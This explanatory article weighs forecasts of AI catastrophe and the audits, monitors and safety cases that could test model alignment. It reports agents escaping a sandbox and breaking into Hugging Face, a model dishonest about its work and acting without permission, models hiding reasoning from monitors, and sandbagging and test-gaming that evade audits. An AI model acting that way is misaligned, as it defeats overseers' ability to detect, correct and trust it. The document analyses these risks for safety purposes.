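These people should not be ranked from least to most worried, because their estimates cover different outcomes. Shlegeris's 20% includes wars that humanity could recover from, while Hubinger's 10% counts only outcomes in which everyone dies. The conditions attached to an estimate matter just as much. For example, someone might put the risk at 50% if companies race and 5% if they slow down, and think a race is 40% likely. Their overall estimate would be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%, but a journalist could truthfully attribute either 50% or 23% to them.

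### Whether anyone can put a number on it

Many of the named sceptics object to estimating the risk at all, or to particular steps in the argument that misalignment could cause a catastrophe, rather than offering a low estimate of their own.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes her alongside Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology. Xing objects that making a virus depends on the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, and fails if any one of these is wrong. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon but finds his account of the companies plausible, according to Talking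 Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

Khlaaf is right that these estimates are very hard to test. Humanity's survival to 2036 wouldn't refute Hubinger, who thinks survival is possible and perhaps likely. Forecasters normally show their skill over many predictions, when events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, but nobody can build such a record on human extinction.

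Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, develop the objection further. They say there are only three known ways to justify a probability to a sceptic:

- **Induction** uses past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these tells us whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.
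- **Deduction** uses a trusted theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids partly because asteroids obey well-understood physics. There is no such theory for AI.
- **Subjective estimation** is what remains, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it amounts to guesswork that looks more rigorous than it is.

They conclude that governments shouldn't base costly restrictions on these numbers. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises one of the expert panels described below.

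Their argument counts equally against reassuring numbers, because if nobody has a sound method for reaching 50%, nobody has one for reaching 0.4%. Christiano agrees that there is no model to rely on but thinks people should act now anyway. His disagreement with the two Princeton researchers is mostly about what to do when nobody knows the odds, and more surveys won't settle it.

### Surveys of AI researchers

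Surveys can at least measure how opinion is spread. The best known come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers several times since 2016. Its 2023 survey asked how likely advances in AI were to wipe out humanity, or to disempower it about as permanently and severely. The median answer from 1,321 people was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

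AI Impacts published its latest survey results in September 2026. SMARTmania reports that 1,489 respondents gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18% for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. The median had doubled since the earlier survey. The answers date from December 2024, so they can't reflect Astra or the incidents of 2026. In both surveys, the mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

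About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for the latest survey replied. The median for the whole field could be far lower if worried researchers were much more likely to reply, or higher if they were less likely to. The question also covers any way AI advances could end in disaster, including misuse and war, so the 10% is not an estimate for misalignment alone.

Critics also say that asking about extinction prompts respondents to think of it. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) contrasts these surveys with a University College London survey that used open-ended questions and produced the 3% figure. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that its 2023 survey asked about outcomes like extinction in four different ways, with a median of 5% for three and 10% for the other. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one phrase, but it doesn't answer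 the criticism, because all four versions raise the subject. The two surveys may not conflict, since a researcher could think extinction 5% likely and still name misinformation when asked what worries them.

Estimates of the risk can depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts in late 2025, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a financial loss of $100 billion could count as catastrophic in that study, and the world would survive such a loss.

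### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios:

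| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These numbers are conditional on how fast AI improves, and they don't measure how likely each scenario is. Experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2050 or 2100 five times as likely. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before the death toll got so high.

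This event only partly overlaps with a civilisational catastrophe. Humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its population, and the event excludes a takeover in which few people died. The survey also closed a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The panel was much more pessimistic about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, twice the public's 35%. Superforecasters therefore take harm from AI seriously, but they have tended to doubt that it would become severe enough to wipe out humanity.

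*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a newer project in which AI systems make the forecasts. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The project also forecasts much smaller losses, which is useful because people can check those forecasts. However, accuracy in forecasting small accidents may not carry over to forecasts about a system that is deliberately trying to take power.

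### An attempt to close the gap

In 2022, the Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants had incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much.

One explanation was that they hadn't talked for long enough, or that nobody had put the case for AI risk well. The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results.

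They recruited 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. For the concerned group, they looked for 11 people likely to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI.

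The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A takeover that left most people alive and fairly prosperous would not count, so these forecasts leave out part of what Christiano fears.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and could question outside experts. Participants debated online, and members of the two sides met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

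| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The sceptics' arguments contributed little to this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

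They also agreed that there was about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would happen next, including whether AI systems would develop dangerous goals and whether society would respond well.

### Which questions would move them

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They looked mainly for ones that would have an answer by 2030.

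A person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, the researchers describe someone who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening. This person would lower their estimate to 6.2% if the event happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't, so the average is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. By the researchers' measure, the answer to a question about whether such an event will happen is only 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. At least half of the participants in each group had a question at least that informative.

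One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, while the concerned group would be reassured by a no. The researchers calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

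The other top questions mostly mattered to one side. Concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research. Sceptics would respond more to lethal new technologies, or to AI harmfully seeking power in the real world. Both groups also said they would be strongly influenced if their own peers changed their minds. The economic effects of AI, though often debated, were a weak crux.

Most of these questions will not resolve until 2030. AISI's tests of self-copying skills and the July attack are both relevant to the question about METR, but neither clearly settles it, because the tests were simplified and the agents in the attack weren't trying to keep themselves running.

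Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to more general beliefs. Sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, and concerned participants from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader replied that anyone predicting a break with history has to use such arguments, while another pointed out that long arguments about the future are usually wrong.

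The same participants' estimates were much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as the loss of half the population or widespread misery. The median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. Several sceptics also objected to the idea that they were unconcerned, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

A peer-reviewed account followed in 2025 under the title *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

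### The forecasters' record on AI progress

Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that were settled within two years. Nobody knows how well that skill carries over to questions about AI in 2100, and they have underestimated recent AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, they predicted that AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts predicted 2030. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI later achieved.

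This is a reason to take rapid progress more seriously than the sceptics did in 2022, but it doesn't show that the concerned group is right about catastrophe. Someone can badly underestimate how soon AI will solve olympiad problems and still be right that people will keep control of it. The experts on the 2026 panel put the risk for 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, so they considered catastrophe unlikely even in the rapid case.

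### Who gets asked, and what they might gain

The choice of respondents can matter more than any of this. A Harvard audience answered a slightly modified version of the AI Impacts question before a public event on AI risk, and their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the difference to who chose to attend.

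Nanda's estimate also comes from a selective sample. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic whom it found through its own contacts. Many work on safety, and Palisade admits that the group isn't representative. However, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. That suggests the unease extends beyond campaigners, although researchers can favour a slowdown without expecting extinction.

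Some people think the warnings are marketing, because a product that might destroy the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. The technology critic Paris Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products and draws attention away from their more ordinary harms. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, sees the leading companies' calls for government intervention as requests for protection from competition, according to Hindustan Times. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to a few dominant firms setting safety standards for everyone, though he competes with them.

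Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that if warnings of extinction are marketing, they are failing, because they encourage politicians to pause data centres and could damage OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. The article adds that individuals who speak out can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though this doesn't make them wrong.

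Companies that want to keep building and selling AI also have an obvious financial reason to understate the risk. Coxon accuses both of his former employers of playing down how powerful their systems will become. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who thinks the superforecasters' low numbers are probably nearer the truth, told The Irish Times that the people making the decisions are not the ones bearing most of the risk. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invites people to be suspicious of what she says, because an AI company pays her.

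Commercial motives can't explain all of the high estimates. Participants in the adversarial collaboration used pseudonyms, so nobody could become famous for a frightening forecast, yet the median concerned participant still ended at 20%. The concerned participants may have had other reasons to keep their views. One commenter on the study pointed out that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

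## Findings that would tell the two views apart

The best question the adversarial collaboration found would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides. Tests of AI models have a similar difficulty, because a misaligned model that behaves well when watched can produce the same results as a well-aligned one. A good result is evidence of alignment only if a misaligned model would have been less likely to get it.

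Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much this matters:

**P(misaligned | pass) = P(misaligned) × P(pass | misaligned) ÷ P(pass)**

Here P(pass | misaligned) is the chance that a misaligned model would pass an audit, and P(pass) is the chance that a model would pass when nobody knows whether it is aligned. Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned model would pass 95% of the time. If a misaligned model would pass 40% of the time, P(pass) is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.675. A pass then lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to 0.5 × 0.40 ÷ 0.675, or about 30%. If a misaligned model would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the probability only to about 49%.

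| Chance that a misaligned model passes (illustrative) | Probability of misalignment after one pass | After five independent passes | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 1% | 92% |
| 90% | 49% | 43% | 67% |

Five passes are strong evidence in the first row only because the calculation treats the audits as independent. A model that detects that one audit is a test will probably detect the next four as well, so those four add very little evidence.

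The most useful number is the chance that a misaligned model would pass safety tests, and nobody knows it for a leading model. Several kinds of finding would help, either by estimating that chance or by providing evidence that a model can't easily fake.

| What to measure | What to expect if safety gains offset weaker monitoring | What to expect if they don't | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
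| Planted flaws that auditors find | Auditors find most of them, even without the chain of thought | They find fewer as models become more capable | Developers, government institutes, academics using open models |
| Match between behaviour and internal states | Good behaviour comes with no internal signs of deception | Such signs turn up behind good behaviour | Anyone with access to a model's internals |
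| Conduct in tests the developer has never seen | About as good as in the developer's own tests | Clearly worse | Outside testers |
| Severe incidents for a given amount of agent work | Fewer, even after allowing for missed cases | Fewer known cases, but a growing share that people discover late | Developers, or a regulator with their logs |
| Alignment of successive models | It keeps up with capability | It stalls or gets worse | Developers and outsiders repeating the same tests |
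| Monitorability of successive models | It recovers, or another method replaces it | It keeps falling and nothing replaces it | Developers and outsiders repeating the same tests |

### Finding flaws that researchers planted

Researchers can estimate how often a misaligned model would pass an audit by making one on purpose and asking people who don't know what is wrong with it to find out. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting errors in the automatic graders that developers use in training, and gave it to four teams of auditors. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only question the model, did not.

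That result was encouraging for auditing without the chain of thought, but it involved only one flaw in one model. *AuditBench* (2026) extends the approach to a collection of models with hidden behaviours, so researchers can compare auditing techniques on the same cases.

The results for sandbagging are less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Sandbagging is also the hardest behaviour for monitors to detect from a log of actions, so audits and monitoring currently share this weakness.

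Small samples are another problem. Suppose auditors find 18 of 20 planted flaws. The standard 95% confidence interval for their true success rate runs from about 68% to 99%, so a flawed model's chance of passing could be about 1% to 32%. If the probability of misalignment was 50% before the audit, and the audit wrongly flags 5% of aligned models, a clean result would lower that probability to between 1% and 25%, which is a wide range for deciding whether to release a model to millions of people.

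Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that brief, specialised training leaves marks in a model's internal states. If auditors rely on those marks, their success is weak evidence that they could find an aim that formed gradually over months of ordinary training.

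In a better test, one team would try as hard as it could to hide a flaw in a leading model, and auditors would examine that model mixed in with several unaltered ones. Only half the auditors would see the chain of thought. If those without it found about as many flaws as the others, losing the chain of thought would matter much less than critics of Astra fear. If they did badly, better scores on behavioural tests would be much less reassuring.

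### Comparing behaviour with what happens inside

An honest model's internal states should differ from those of a model that behaves honestly only until it has a better opportunity to deceive. Activation monitoring could in principle detect the difference. It would be hard for a model to fake agreement between its behaviour and its activations unless it could control its own internal states.

If researchers found the internal signal that appears when a model recognises a test, they could also weaken it and run the test again. If the model still behaved just as well, that would give some support to the offset view. If it started breaking rules, that would be very worrying, though researchers would have to rule out that they had damaged the model.

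OpenAI already collects some of the necessary data. The probes in its monitoring system inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But OpenAI uses these probes to raise alarms. To tell the two views apart, someone would need to publish how often the probes raise alarms when a model's actions and written reasoning both look innocent, and what investigators find in those cases.

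Even then, agreement between behavioural tests and internal probes is valuable only if the two methods fail for different reasons. Researchers can also use planted flaws to check this, by seeing whether the probes catch the flaws that the tests miss.

### Tests that the developer has never seen

A developer that knows about a failure can train against it, so an improvement is more convincing in a situation the developer did not anticipate. The best existing example is AISI's simulated hacking exercise, where Astra did worse than Sol despite doing much better on OpenAI's own tests. This result counts against a broad claim that Astra is better aligned, but Astra was also much more able to complete an attack, which complicates the comparison.

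Real use can also reveal failures that tests don't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff internally tried a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

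People on both sides can cite this case. OpenAI caught the problem while few people were using the model, which the company considers a benefit of releasing models in stages. But the tests had missed the problem, and they could also miss a failure that does more damage the first time it happens.

OpenAI's method for testing resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, would also work well for alignment. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, an attacking model that had played no part in producing the training data wrote half the prompts. Comparing the two halves shows whether Astra learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only familiar ones. An outside body could write alignment tests in secret, run them on each new model and its predecessor, and publish the results alongside the developer's own. It would have to keep replacing the tests, because a developer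 can train against any test it has seen.

If the improvement were about as large in the secret tests as in the developer's, that would be strong evidence for the offset view, at least for models of that generation. AISI's exercise comes closest to such a comparison so far, but it covers only one kind of work.

### Counting severe incidents

A rate needs both a count of incidents and a measure of how much work the agents did, such as hours or tasks. It also needs an estimate of how many incidents nobody found. One way to get this is a method that ecologists use to count animals, in which two separate searches cover the same ground:

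**estimated total = (found by first search × found by second search) ÷ found by both**

For example, suppose monitors flag 40 severe acts in a million hours of agent work. A separate team searches the same logs and finds 30, including 20 that the monitors flagged. The monitors therefore caught two-thirds of the acts the team found. If they caught the same share of all severe acts, there were 40 ÷ ⅔ = 60 in total, and the monitors and the team both missed ten.

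The estimate will be too low if both searches miss the same things. For instance, if the monitors and the team both rely on the model's chain of thought, both will miss most acts that the model didn't write about. The second search should therefore use other evidence, such as complaints from victims or a check of which files changed.

OpenAI has published figures on how fast its monitors respond. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI replayed the July attack through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. When a model in training reached the internet in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

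These response times are good, and far better than in July, but they describe two incidents that OpenAI already knew about, so they can't show what share of incidents the monitors catch. The July replay was also a fairly easy test, since those agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that when OpenAI told Astra it was monitoring the chain of thought, some of the model's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning.

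Nobody outside the companies can calculate the rate, because the companies hold both the logs and the totals. A falling rate would support the offset view only if the companies also showed that their monitors were still catching as large a share of incidents. Publishing how each incident came to light would also help. A growing share discovered by outsiders or victims would suggest that monitoring was getting worse, even if the total was falling.

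### Following the trend from model to model

A single comparison, such as Sol with Astra, can't show whether alignment keeps pace with capability, but there are now a few more models to compare. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who told the Wall Street Journal that the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse in two respects. She said it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe.

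Honesty and respect for scope were two of Astra's biggest improvements over Sol, so such gains evidently don't carry over automatically to the next model. GPT-6.2 Astra then scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The record is one large improvement, one reversal that OpenAI caught before release, and one model with little change. This series is too short to show a trend, so it doesn't support a confident forecast that alignment will keep improving.

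OpenAI hopes to make later versions from the same base model with more reinforcement learning. If that works, the fault probably came from one round of training, not the model's greater capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation as the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A critic could reply that a process that can undo a main safety improvement within weeks is not very reliable, even if the company notices.

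The trend in monitorability is harder to use as evidence. Prominent people on both sides expect it to keep falling, so a further fall wouldn't favour either view. A real recovery would be more informative, especially if a more capable model became easier to monitor without writing much more. So would a demonstration that another method catches what chain-of-thought monitoring used to catch.

Researchers need to measure the two trends together because the offset view depends on gains in one making up for losses in the other. If both improved over several model generations, people who hold the catastrophe view would have to explain why, and "the models are hiding it better" would become less convincing.

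### The limit that OpenAI promised

After releasing Astra, OpenAI said more about what a limit on further loss of monitorability should involve, but it had not given a number by the end of November.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published that month, Pachocki proposes basing a common limit for all developers partly on perplexity. This measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, measured on its own computer code:

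| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Approximate perplexity, if OpenAI uses natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects the next major new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The differences look tiny, but Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities have appeared as the number fell, and that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which value. He doesn't know what the next ones will be, but he expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse and models to become more aware of tests and training.

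He proposes that developers agree not to go past a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. As PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out, he set neither the first limit nor a date. About a week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the criteria for passing the first threshold focus on monitorability, without specifying how much would be enough.

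OpenAI's September promise covered how far the monitorability of its own models could fall. The November proposal is instead for a shared limit on capability, which depends on other companies agreeing to it. If they don't, it is unclear what OpenAI would hold itself to.

Perplexity is related to monitorability, though. OpenAI researchers including Pachocki linked better pretraining, measured by lower perplexity, to unwritten reasoning, so limiting how low perplexity can go would also limit one cause of the decline in monitorability. It wouldn't limit the control over the chain of thought that models gain in reinforcement learning. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity also fails to capture the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, and that companies use different test data. Microsoft's AI chief has also raised the objection about test data.

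A limit on monitorability could be much simpler to state. For example, a developer might promise not to train a more capable model unless monitors caught at least 90% of planted sabotage attempts, with at most one false alarm per hundred innocent tasks. Those figures are invented, but an outsider could check whether the company had kept a promise in that form. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which Mowshowitz says is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could set the same test for all three companies.

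### Safety cases

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence into one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. The developer breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, so that a reviewer can see exactly which evidence the conclusion rests on.

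On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a proposal for what a developer should have to show before a reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes its three parts as alignment training, containment and monitoring. The developer would argue that the model is unlikely to misbehave, that it couldn't reach anything important if it did, and that people would stop it in time if it could.

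The first two columns below summarise the proposal. The third gives examples of findings that would defeat each claim.

| Claim | Evidence a developer should have | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Training doesn't reward misbehaviour | AI agents and people have checked the training tasks; graders penalise attempts to exploit the test environment; recognition of tests stays below a set threshold | Reviewers find that a run rewarded agents for probing systems they shouldn't touch, as happened before the July attack |
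| The model can't get out | Frontier models have repeatedly attacked the sandbox and every service the model could touch, and the developer has closed the gaps | A model reaches the internet, as happened on 20 September |
| People will notice and intervene | A live monitor catches most misaligned actions; serious alerts reach a person and can pause the run; agents can't alter the records | Monitors miss a planted attack, or an alert goes unanswered and the run continues |

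Under the proposal, several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would also review the safety case, and any of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on a Chinese technology site. The executives responsible for the run would answer for the safety case and any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. This rule would not have stopped the hacking test on 27 June, because on-call staff responded to the alert and chose to let the test continue.

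The guidelines have two obvious gaps. They cover reinforcement learning but not the use of the finished model, inside or outside the company, and all the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model. In September, Pachocki called for widely mandated safety bars and suggested that third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. A veto would be more convincing if one of these held it instead of an executive.

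OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because AI systems develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability. By November it had added safety cases to its own process, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to customers.

During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now trains its frontier models with no live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI depends more on the model's alignment. Losing monitorability would therefore most weaken the safety case for training, when better alignment can do least to compensate.

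It also weakens the later cases indirectly, because some of the evidence for alignment comes from reading the chain of thought. A good safety case would state this reliance and show how much of the evidence would remain without the chain of thought.

### What outside evaluators can see

Most of these findings would be more convincing if they came from someone who doesn't sell the model. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Altman backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the pace of AI development, and supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems. The evaluators would work inside the companies, so that they could watch a model develop instead of visiting shortly before its release.

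It isn't yet clear what embedded evaluators can see. The known examples of outside access, by Apollo, AISI and the investigators of the July attack, were all shorter visits or tests, with significant gaps in what the outsiders could read or investigate.

In the audit by Marks and colleagues, the team that failed was the one that could only talk to the model. This suggests that an embedded evaluator with a chat window and a few weeks could add another set of behavioural scores but would probably miss a well-hidden flaw. To check the claims in a safety case, the evaluator would also need access to the model's internals, training data and unedited reasoning, and to logs of what agents did inside the company. The evaluator would have to be free to publish unwelcome findings to be useful in a dispute.

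At the end of November, Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI. A law could set rules on access for every developer at once, whereas a company can withdraw voluntary access when it becomes inconvenient.

### What no test on present models can settle

If researchers did all of this and the results were good, they would know much more about current models, but they would still need an assumption to apply the results to far more capable models. A theory of how AI generalises from its training could supply that assumption. Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to develop such a theory soon without help from more powerful AI, so they may have to build a more dangerous system before they can assess its risks.

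Tests on present models also can't show whether a future system would take a real opportunity to seize power, whether it could keep it against opposition, or whether governments and companies would react in time. Good evidence on planted flaws and incidents would narrow the dispute about the next few models, but people could still disagree about the long run.

Both sides therefore argue for acting before the evidence is in. For people who hold the catastrophe view, the reason is that waiting for proof could mean waiting until the mistake is irreversible. The reasoning resembles buying insurance. A delay is worthwhile if

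**reduction in the chance of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe > cost of the delay**

For someone who thinks a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. They need to know that the delay would lower the risk by that much, but not whether the risk is 2% or 50%.

The main reply is that a delay might not reduce the risk. If one careful company stops, a less careful one may overtake it, and attackers may get better tools before defenders do. Pachocki also argues that progress in safety has been linked to progress in AI generally. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was central to training the first AI assistants to behave well, and nobody could monitor a chain of thought until models reasoned in one. On this argument, stopping would also delay the discoveries that could make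 AI safe.

This objection is serious if one company stops alone, but much weaker if companies stop together, since a shared pause would not give a less careful company the lead. It also depends on each new model helping safety research more than it adds to the danger. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but doubts that this progress will be fast enough to allow pretraining to speed up as much as it otherwise could.

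Some companies have already acted without waiting for such findings. OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Altman and Brockman go further, arguing for limits on how much smarter than people AI should become, even if developers align it perfectly. Their reason is that people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. If they are right, developers would have a reason to hold back even when alignment tests find no problems.
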